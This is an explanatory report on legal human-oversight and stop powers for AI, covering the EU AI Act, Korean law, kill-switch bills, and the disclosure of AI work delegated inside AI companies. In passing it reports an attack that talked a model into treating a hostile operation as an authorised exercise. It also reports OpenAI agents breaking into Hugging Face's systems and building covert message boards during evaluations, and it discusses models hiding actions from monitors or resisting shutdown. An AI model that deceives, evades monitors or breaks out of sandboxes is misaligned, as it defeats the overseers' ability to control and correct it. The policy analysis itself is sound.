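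Under paragraph 3, oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, if technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the hiring software might block a rejection until someone has opened the application, or the provider might use the manual to tell employers to have a second recruiter check a sample of rejections.

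Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do:

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. The recruiter might need to know that scores are unreliable for applicants with foreign qualifications, and to see when the rejection rate suddenly doubles.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong.
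- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 58 is of little use to a recruiter who doesn't know whether it is a percentage, a rank or a probability.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene, or halt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. Who has the legal authority to order a halt is a separate matter.

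The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies every item in the list. Item (b) is probably the weakest, because a warning banner might keep a recruiter aware of automation bias without making her any less likely to follow the system's score. Item (d) gives her a power she can use if her employer lets her.

Paragraph 4 doesn't require a person to approve an output before it takes effect. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation, as long as people can oversee the system. A supervisor on the loop may therefore be enough.

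### Two people for a biometric match

Under paragraph 5, the deployer of a remote biometric identification system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. These systems identify people from a distance, typically by comparing a face in a crowd with a database. The category excludes software that only confirms that a traveller matches her passport.

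The word "separately" matters because letting the second reviewer see the first reviewer's answer would probably make their errors more correlated, and a second reviewer catches fewer errors when that happens. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of false matches. But two people looking at the same blurred image tend to make the same mistakes, even when they work separately. If p is each reviewer's error rate and r is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability p² + r × p(1 − p). With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, that is 12%, so the second reviewer removes 40% of the errors instead of 80%.

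The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception weakens the check where an error can be most serious. The exception has to come from the law, though, so a police force can't grant it to itself.

### What the deployer must staff

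The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The main one is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. This duty would apply, for example, to an employer that notices its software rejecting nearly every applicant over 50. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions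 about people must tell those people too.

Article 26 covers three of the five elements of a real review fairly directly: competence, power and, through the instructions and training, information. It sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload. "Necessary support" could include enough time, but a regulator or court would have to read it that way. The article also doesn't expressly protect an overseer whose manager punishes her for overriding the software too often.

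Under the Act, banks and other financial institutions count as meeting the general monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. This avoids two sets of paperwork, but compliance with rules written to keep a bank sound may not show whether a loan officer can overrule a credit score.

### Where responsibility can fall between them

The provider understands the system, but the deployer controls the staffing and may know little about how the system fails. The Act connects them mainly through the instructions for use, so oversight depends heavily on how specific those instructions are.

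Suppose the plant in Lille receives 400 applications in a week. The manual requires employers to spend at least five minutes checking each one, or about 33 hours in total. The manufacturer gives one recruiter eight hours to check them all, or 72 seconds per application. The manufacturer has probably breached Article 26, because it isn't following the manual's instructions.

Now suppose the manual says only that "a trained person should review the results", and the recruiter, who is trained, spends 72 seconds on each. The manufacturer can argue that it followed the instructions, and the provider can argue that it identified an oversight measure and left its customer to carry it out. Article 26 preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it implements the provider's measures. A regulator could still argue that the instructions were too vague for effective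 oversight, or that the recruiter lacked support, but neither argument is certain to succeed.

The provider also has a commercial reason to be vague, because a manual that requires 33 hours of checking makes the product look more expensive than a rival's. Either company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for a breach, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small businesses. Such fines may not make the provider more specific, because it risks one only if a regulator decides that a vague instruction breaks the law.

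Some deployers don't realise that they have duties. Writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a practitioner who prepares companies for the Act lists "That is the vendor's job" among common misconceptions. An employer that buys a compliant system still has its own duties.

The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that a deployer can also become a provider under Article 25(1), for instance by changing a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A manufacturer that set up a general-purpose AI agent to rank job applicants could therefore have to meet Article 14 itself, even though it has never seen the product's inner workings.

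### The dates and the unfinished standards

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed them. It is separate from the proposal to amend Article 22 of the GDPR. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployer's duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Article 14 follows the same timetable. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that the amendment pushed back the high-risk duties as a whole.

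These duties generally apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. An employer that buys hiring software in November 2027 and never upgrades it could therefore avoid both articles for years.

The law firm William Fry reports that the Commission justified the delay partly by the readiness of technical standards and guidance. These matter because the Act doesn't define "effectively". If a provider follows a harmonised standard (one the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal), its product is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

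The standard on human oversight is still a draft. Germany's standards body published an English version on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The contents list there includes clauses on the "reaction timeframe", on "overload and conflict" and on testing for automation bias, which Article 14 does not cover. A testing requirement would go well beyond the awareness of automation bias that paragraph 4 calls for.

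The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has no separate category for prior approval, although its part on biometric systems covers technical ways to prevent "unreviewed identification outputs". For most high-risk systems, the standard therefore looks likely to have people supervise the system as it runs and intervene when needed, or review its outputs afterwards.

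Related standards are at different stages. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that on 19 October the Commission announced the Official Journal reference for EN 18286, a quality management standard and the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from the European standards committee CEN, was sent to national members for comment in May. The oversight standard depends partly on the risk management standard, because a provider has to identify the risks before choosing how people should watch for them.

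On 27 November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how the standards are made. This matters because, if the standard accepts a 72-second review, a worker will find it much harder to challenge such a review, and she will probably have had no part in writing the standard.

The Commission's guidance is also incomplete. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported that guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due on 2 February 2026, and that comments on the late draft were open until 23 June. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. Meanwhile, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has issued its own guide to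 Article 14.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has a duty of this kind under its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares the AI policies of seven countries and the EU, describes South Korea as combining this comprehensive statute with support for the AI industry.

Article 34 of the Korean act covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Businesses must arrange for people to manage and supervise these systems, have a risk management plan, take measures to protect users, and keep records of what they have done. Unlike EU law, the article does not list what an overseer must be able to do, and it leaves the detail to a decree and official guidance.

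The Korean and EU laws also divide responsibility differently. The Korean duties fall on businesses that develop AI or use it to offer products and services. A company that buys hiring software for its own recruitment may count as a "user", which has no duty under Article 34 to appoint a competent overseer. The EU would regulate that company as a deployer. The Korean approach makes it harder for two companies to blame each other, but it may not cover the employer that sets the recruiter's workload.

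Penalties are much lower in Korea, where the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly €18,000. For this duty, the fine applies when a business disobeys a corrective order. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. For a large company, the order is likely to matter more than the fine.

### What makes a gate bind in software

A law can require that people be able to intervene but fail to ensure that the software follows their commands. Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, argues in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the American military's Directive 3000.09 "describes a requirement without supplying a mechanism". He identifies three gaps between the authority a commander holds and the authority a machine exercises, and proposes a design property for each.

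One gap comes from slow review. If a system acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can respond, in practice it acted without authority, although the commander is still responsible for the result. The invoice agent would create the same gap if it paid within five seconds while the finance manager needed two minutes to read each entry on her live list. Oktenli would require the system to wait for a limited time before a high-stakes action, and to abort if approval doesn't arrive.

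Another gap arises when individually harmless steps cause harm together. Suppose hiring software first removes applicants with incomplete forms, then those without a certain diploma, then those who live more than 40 minutes away. Each looks reasonable, but together these filters might exclude almost everyone from one part of the city. A reviewer who sees one filter at a time can't detect this.

Oktenli proposes stricter approval for graver consequences. A military system might collect more sensor data on its own, but a person would have to authorise a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. The system would also pass decisions to a person when its inputs were less reliable. This approach works when a sequence ends in an obviously serious action, but less well for the hiring filters, because no single one is grave. A law would also need to limit the combined effect, as the human resources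 director in IMDA's payroll example does by capping the total transfer.

Someone may still persuade an AI system to ignore its own safeguards. Oktenli cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers got an AI model to treat a hostile operation against about thirty organisations as an authorised exercise. He would therefore put the binding check outside the model, at the point where the action happens, and preferably anchor it in hardware that the AI system doesn't control. The model's own safeguards would remain as a first layer.

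| Gap | Required property | Possible wording in a law |
|---|---|---|
| The action finishes before anyone can review it | A default to inaction | "If no authorised person approves within the set time, the system shall not act." |
| Harmless steps add up to harm | Stricter approval for graver consequences | "The level of approval shall reflect the consequences of an action, including its combined effect with related actions." |
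| Someone talks the system out of its restraint | Permission enforced outside the model | "A mechanism that the AI system cannot alter shall enforce the approval requirement." |

The external check would also help a regulator, who could test whether it blocks unapproved actions without understanding how the model reasons. If it worked correctly, it would also have stopped the n8n workflows from going ahead after a person had chosen Reject. Oktenli argues for the design but reports no trial of such a mechanism, so its reliability in the field is an open question.

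Article 14 contains parts of this proposal. Its requirement that oversight match the system's risks resembles graded approval. Sharma and Pursiainen list built-in constraints that the system can't override among the measures the Act calls for where relevant. But Article 14 has no general rule that a system must treat silence as refusal, and such a rule would sometimes be dangerous. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds, where waiting for a person could let a failure spread. The Act's phrase "a safe state" suits these cases better, because for some systems the safe state is to keep running under simpler controls.

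### Appearance and substance

Critics object that these duties create only the appearance of oversight. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue that Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities". One person may have to monitor the system, detect faults, interpret results, intervene and decide when to stop it, even if she doesn't fully understand it. They also think EU law relies on people too readily and may protect a flawed human practice when a well-designed automated one would do better.

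McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains who the human in the loop is or how exactly to comply. She describes companies that dismissed experienced staff to pay for AI and then hired them back as contractors to supervise it. She also cites a report that several contractors OpenAI relied on to grade its models' answers had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading, which suggests that even people paid to check an AI system may hand the checking to another one.

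The main reply is that the Act was never meant to rely on oversight alone. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. An overseer of a well-tested system should therefore have fewer errors to catch. Sharma and Pursiainen add that laws of this kind set broad boundary conditions, while technical standards are often more precise. On this view, the vagueness that McClune criticises is temporary, and the draft standard's clauses on overload and automation bias would supply much of the missing detail.

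That reply is reasonable as a defence of the Act's structure, but it makes the protection depend on an unfinished standard. It also doesn't fully answer the critics, because people tend to stop watching a system that is usually right, as Uber's safety driver did. Schwemer and Koivisto suggest decision quality and error rates as possible benchmarks for human involvement. A duty based on those benchmarks would make the employer measure how many of the software's mistakes its recruiters catch, which neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires.

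## Legal powers to stop a running system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for a "stop" button or something similar, but it doesn't specify who must press it or when. This gap matters most for systems that act continuously. A finance manager can judge a single €80,000 payment before approving it, but if she lets an AI agent pay small bills all night, she is approving a program that may behave differently after a supplier changes its invoice format or an engineer installs an update. Prior approval can't catch a fault that appears only while the system runs, so somebody also needs the power to halt it.

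A law that creates such a power has to settle five things:

- **Who may use it.** On a Toyota production line, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, any worker can pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. A law might instead give the power to one government minister.
- **On what evidence.** The standard could be a suspicion, a written finding or proof before a judge.
- **How fast.** The law must say when the system has to stop, and whether it stays off during an appeal.
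- **Which copies and machines.** Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. An order to stop "the model" could mean one of them or all of them.
- **Who may restart it.** That person also needs to know what went wrong.

### Stop powers in electronic trading

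Financial regulators have already faced this problem, because trading software can send thousands of orders before anyone reads the first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Until then, some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name with no check in between.

The rule requires a broker to automatically block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a broker can't rely on a customer's promise to police itself. A narrow exception lets another registered broker handle certain regulatory checks. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

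Since January 2018, the EU has required any firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one without stopping everything. Its compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. Trading venues also have their own kill function, which helps if the firm's systems have failed.

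The EU rule is unusually clear about who must be able to cancel orders, how fast, and which orders. But cancelling unexecuted orders does not undo trades that have already gone through.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. In July 2012 it installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

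When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated the old function. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, so it kept going. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. The firm lost over $460 million.

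Knight owned the servers and didn't need anyone's permission to switch them off. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold. At the average pace these positions grew, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. The monitoring screen raised no alarm and didn't display the limit, so whoever was watching had to remember it.

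Staff then tried to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight had no written procedure requiring them to disconnect the system before investigating.

In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and it agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The fine equaled about 70 seconds of the losses. The prospect of such losses was a far bigger incentive to install proper controls, but it had not been enough. The case supports automatic limits more than a stop button, since no supervisor could have reacted within a second.

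### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, would create legal powers to stop AI systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed it in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The bill covers companies that offer AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them, if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing.

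These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
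- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last of these is very broad and might cover a chatbot that learned to flatter people to keep them talking. The main limit is that the government's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", so the order could slow a system down or restrict one account.

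The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This could exclude the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's agents were being trained and evaluated at the time. Yet lawmakers cited that breach in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). Lieu could reply that the exclusion ends when a system escapes the test. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports that reading by requiring a controlled environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

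An order would take effect without a judge. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, during which the order would remain in force. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its activity data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then have to verify compliance, by inspection if necessary. But an order would have no expiry date, and the bill has no procedure for restarting the system. A company whose request failed would depend on the Secretary's goodwill or the court.

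### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, is a broader bill on the most advanced models, from Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that this means a present or impending risk that the model materially contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

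This power covers development, public release and a company's internal use, including models that only its own researchers use. An order could apply to everyone, or only to certain users, purposes or channels.

The Secretary could act in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary could issue it without advance notice if the danger left no time for notice. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order needs a written finding with reasons, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding.

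The timetable is tight for the government too. If the company asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary can't simply issue another provisional order on the same facts.

Of the proposals, the bill covers copies most thoroughly. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order also applies to versions made by further training, compressing or merging the model, and to later models trained substantially on its outputs or weights. Without this clause, a company could make a small change and restart the same system under a new name. The order also binds the company's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and works with them to evade it. However, no order can recall weights that outsiders have already downloaded.

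It also sets rules for restarting. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order when those conditions are met or the danger has passed, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

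Someone in government still has to understand the model well enough to make these findings. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would implement it. The bill does require licensed outside evaluators to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, so they would supply part of the evidence.

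### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should have legal authority to block dangerous deployments, with rules designed to prevent overreach. It then circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft bill would require the Commerce Department to go to court to suspend a model. The department would have to show a federal judge a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model.

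Under the draft bill described in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Hashim adds that the bill would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, so it might make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today.

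### The proposals compared

Whether the government can act depends heavily on each proposal's trigger. If a widely used coding agent hid some of its actions from a monitor, Homeland Security could issue an order under the Kill Switch Act at once, even if nobody had been harmed, because concealment is a covered incident. Under the other two proposals, the government would have to connect the concealment to a possible disaster.

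Suppose an evaluator finds on Monday that a model gives workable instructions for a biological weapon, and the company plans to release it on Friday. Under the Kill Switch Act, the government probably couldn't issue an order, because no incident has occurred. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could block the release before Friday. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have until Friday to persuade a judge.

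| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident that has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk above a similar threshold |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Main safeguards | Proportionate orders; reconsideration; court review | Time limits; hearing; duty to lift the order; court review of final orders | Proof in court before any order; no deference to the government |
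| Status | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and sent to two committees | Discussion draft; Anthropic has promised changes |

The U.S. House of Representatives record gives the date for the Kill Switch Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that, as of September, that bill had last been referred to committees. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass his bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But in September, Semafor judged that only a different bill, which senators from both parties were still drafting, had a chance of passing before 2027.

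### Speed and the risk of misuse

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court requirement after the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him calling the power to halt a model "substantial". He wanted safeguards against its abuse, but also wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace dangers. He accepted that the standard of proof mustn't be so high that nobody uses the power.

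Mowshowitz replies that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with advanced AI would be permanent. He points out that Cimino's own comparison, to American workplace safety law, supports this. That law lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. The order can last at most five days, so the employer soon gets a hearing.

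A rough calculation helps to show when waiting for a judge is worse than suspending a model at once. Suppose suspension costs the developer and its customers $20 million a day and would prevent an incident that would cause $1 billion in damage. Waiting a day is then worse if the chance of the incident that day is above 2%. For a $100 billion disaster, the threshold is 0.02%. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. That is a reason to let officials act on incomplete evidence, but it would also make it hard to show that an official was using the risk as a pretext.

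The fear of misuse has a precedent from earlier in 2026, when an export control directive from the Trump administration led Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. Mowshowitz thinks this episode damaged relations with American allies and the reliability of American technology. He concludes that a formal power with quick court review would be better than improvised orders. Anthropic could conclude the opposite, that officials who have already stopped its products shouldn't get an easier way to do it again.

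The FRONTIER Act makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act wouldn't stop an official from restricting a model another way for a genuinely different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival. An official might also get the same result by privately threatening to issue an order, which would leave no record for Congress or a court to examine.

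The power to issue a short-term order before a hearing seems justified for risks this large. The FRONTIER Act's weak point is that, except on constitutional grounds, courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A 45-day suspension could seriously harm a company that depends on one model, and its customers. If the invoice agent ran on that model, the manufacturer would have to process 400 invoices a week by hand until it found a replacement. Requiring a judge to confirm the order within five days, as in workplace safety law, would protect the company better and hardly delay the first stop.

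### Restarting too soon

OpenAI stopped and restarted its own evaluations before the Hugging Face breach. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) describes the sequence, drawing on OpenAI's technical report. Weeks before the breach, security staff noticed that agents were using a shared software service as a message board, but advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. When the agents' activity later disrupted the service, OpenAI took it offline.

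The people who led that later response didn't know about the message board. They fixed the vulnerability they had found and tightened access, and the evaluations resumed. The agents then built a new message board and used it to share discoveries between tasks.

OpenAI had repaired the service, but the people in charge of the repair didn't know what the agents had been doing with it. Singh therefore wants a safety team to review the findings of both research and security staff before any restart, and to have the authority to refuse it. The company would have to record its reasons for going ahead. The FRONTIER Act's conditions for lifting an order would serve a similar purpose when the government has stopped a system, but they don't apply when a company stops one itself. OpenAI has since said it is clarifying who can stop evaluations and who can authorise restarting them.

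### Two and a half hours at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI described another delay. Monitoring flagged a run within 15 minutes, and a person saw the flag three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that.

A person was aware of the problem within 18 minutes, but the stop took another two and a half hours, nearly 90% of the total time. An agent taking 2,000 actions an hour would have taken another 5,000 during that delay. The delay was more than three times as long as the entire Knight Capital disaster.

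OpenAI was running the system, so it didn't need a government order or a judge's permission to stop it. The person who saw the flag may have lacked the authority to act, or spent the time investigating or looking for someone who could decide. In any of these cases, OpenAI as an organisation had the power to stop the run but didn't use it quickly. Whether the delay mattered depends on what the run could still do in the meantime.

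Neither bill in Congress directly addresses this kind of delay. The Kill Switch Act requires companies to be able to shut a system down, but it doesn't set a maximum time between an alert and a halt. The FRONTIER Act requires a timeline for compliance, but only in an order the government has already issued. An evaluator can also take up to 72 hours to refer a danger to the government, so the company's own staff will usually have to act first when a system is fast-moving.

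A law could require the system to pause automatically if nobody with authority responds to a serious alert within, say, ten minutes. Stock exchanges already do something similar when they halt trading after prices move by an amount fixed in advance, under a rule that Rosenbacke and colleagues say was written "when everyone was calm". Drills could test whether the pause works.

The difficulty is deciding which alerts are serious. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pausing for every flag would mean about ten pauses a minute, and engineers would soon look for a way to switch the rule off. The automatic pause would have to be limited to a much smaller group of alerts, such as an agent reaching a network it has no permission to use.

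## Disclosure of what AI companies have delegated to AI

A government with the power to halt a model also needs to know what the model does inside the company that built it. An AI company can let its agents run experiments, check one another's work and approve the next training run, and outsiders may not know. A disclosure duty would make the company report which decisions people still make, but would not require human approval for any decision.

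Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research have made the most detailed proposal for such a duty. They use "Handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of all AI research and development to agents that a company runs internally. Handoff is complete when AI agents develop their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises the work. The researchers fear that an agent with goals its developers didn't intend could influence how the company trains and tests its next model. That model might then inherit the same goals and be better at pursuing them.

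### Work, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues treat work, review and decision-making as functions that an AI company can delegate separately. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to make a training program run faster. The agent does the work by writing and testing new code. A second AI system does the review by checking the record of the agent's actions for mistakes or sabotage. Somebody then decides whether to use the new code in a training run that will cost millions of dollars. Pistillo and colleagues divide decision-making into choosing research directions and authorising steps that would be harmful or hard to reverse if wrong.

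*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. Pistillo and colleagues put the figure above 90% by November.

AI also does much of the code review. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai.

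People still make the largest decisions, though agents have begun to make smaller ones. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale where 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours of work, for about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

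The summary of the Apollo report claims more than this evidence supports. It infers from Claude's growing share of the work that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. But the body of the report describes decision-making as the least delegated function and says that consequential decisions remain under human control. The summary also states that companies expect to complete Handoff between 2027 and 2028. One of the two sources it cites for those dates is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but one that works "under human supervision", which would not be complete Handoff.

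### What "Claude leads 26%" means

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. Pistillo and colleagues quote the paper's best-known figure, that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

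The figure comes from a scale of automation that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (fully autonomous AI). At level 3, "AI collaborates", the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "AI leads", it completes most of the task from a general request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the results. Anthropic puts more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above, so roughly two-thirds is at level 3. It reports no measured R&D work at level 5.

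This is a useful measure of how closely people direct the agents, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast. However, it doesn't measure how well people supervise the work at level 4, since an engineer who studies a result for an hour and one who approves it unread would both count as approving it. The figure also doesn't show which tasks Claude leads, and delegating the design of a safety test is very different from delegating the tidying of old code.

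An average can also hide a project in which people do little of the work. Suppose a company has four research projects of equal size. It reports 25% whether AI leads a quarter of the tasks in each project or every task in one project and none in the other three. In the second case, the agents in that one project choose the experiments, run them and interpret the results, and people see mainly what the agents give them to approve. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the level for each kind of task and to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

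### What an agent workday measures

OpenAI compares the time its agents run with the time its researchers work. For every human workday, agents ran for 3.1 workdays in September and 5.7 by November. Pistillo and colleagues take the November figure from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the sequel to an earlier publication of the same title. At the November ratio, if ten researchers each work eight hours, their agents run for a total of 456 hours.

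OpenAI's count of AI-agent workdays measures running time in eight-hour units, not discoveries or successful experiments, so it doesn't show how much faster the company's research has become (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). An agent that repeats the same mistake all night adds as much to the total as one that spends the night finding a better training method. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent activity because research has many other bottlenecks.

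Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They handle 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

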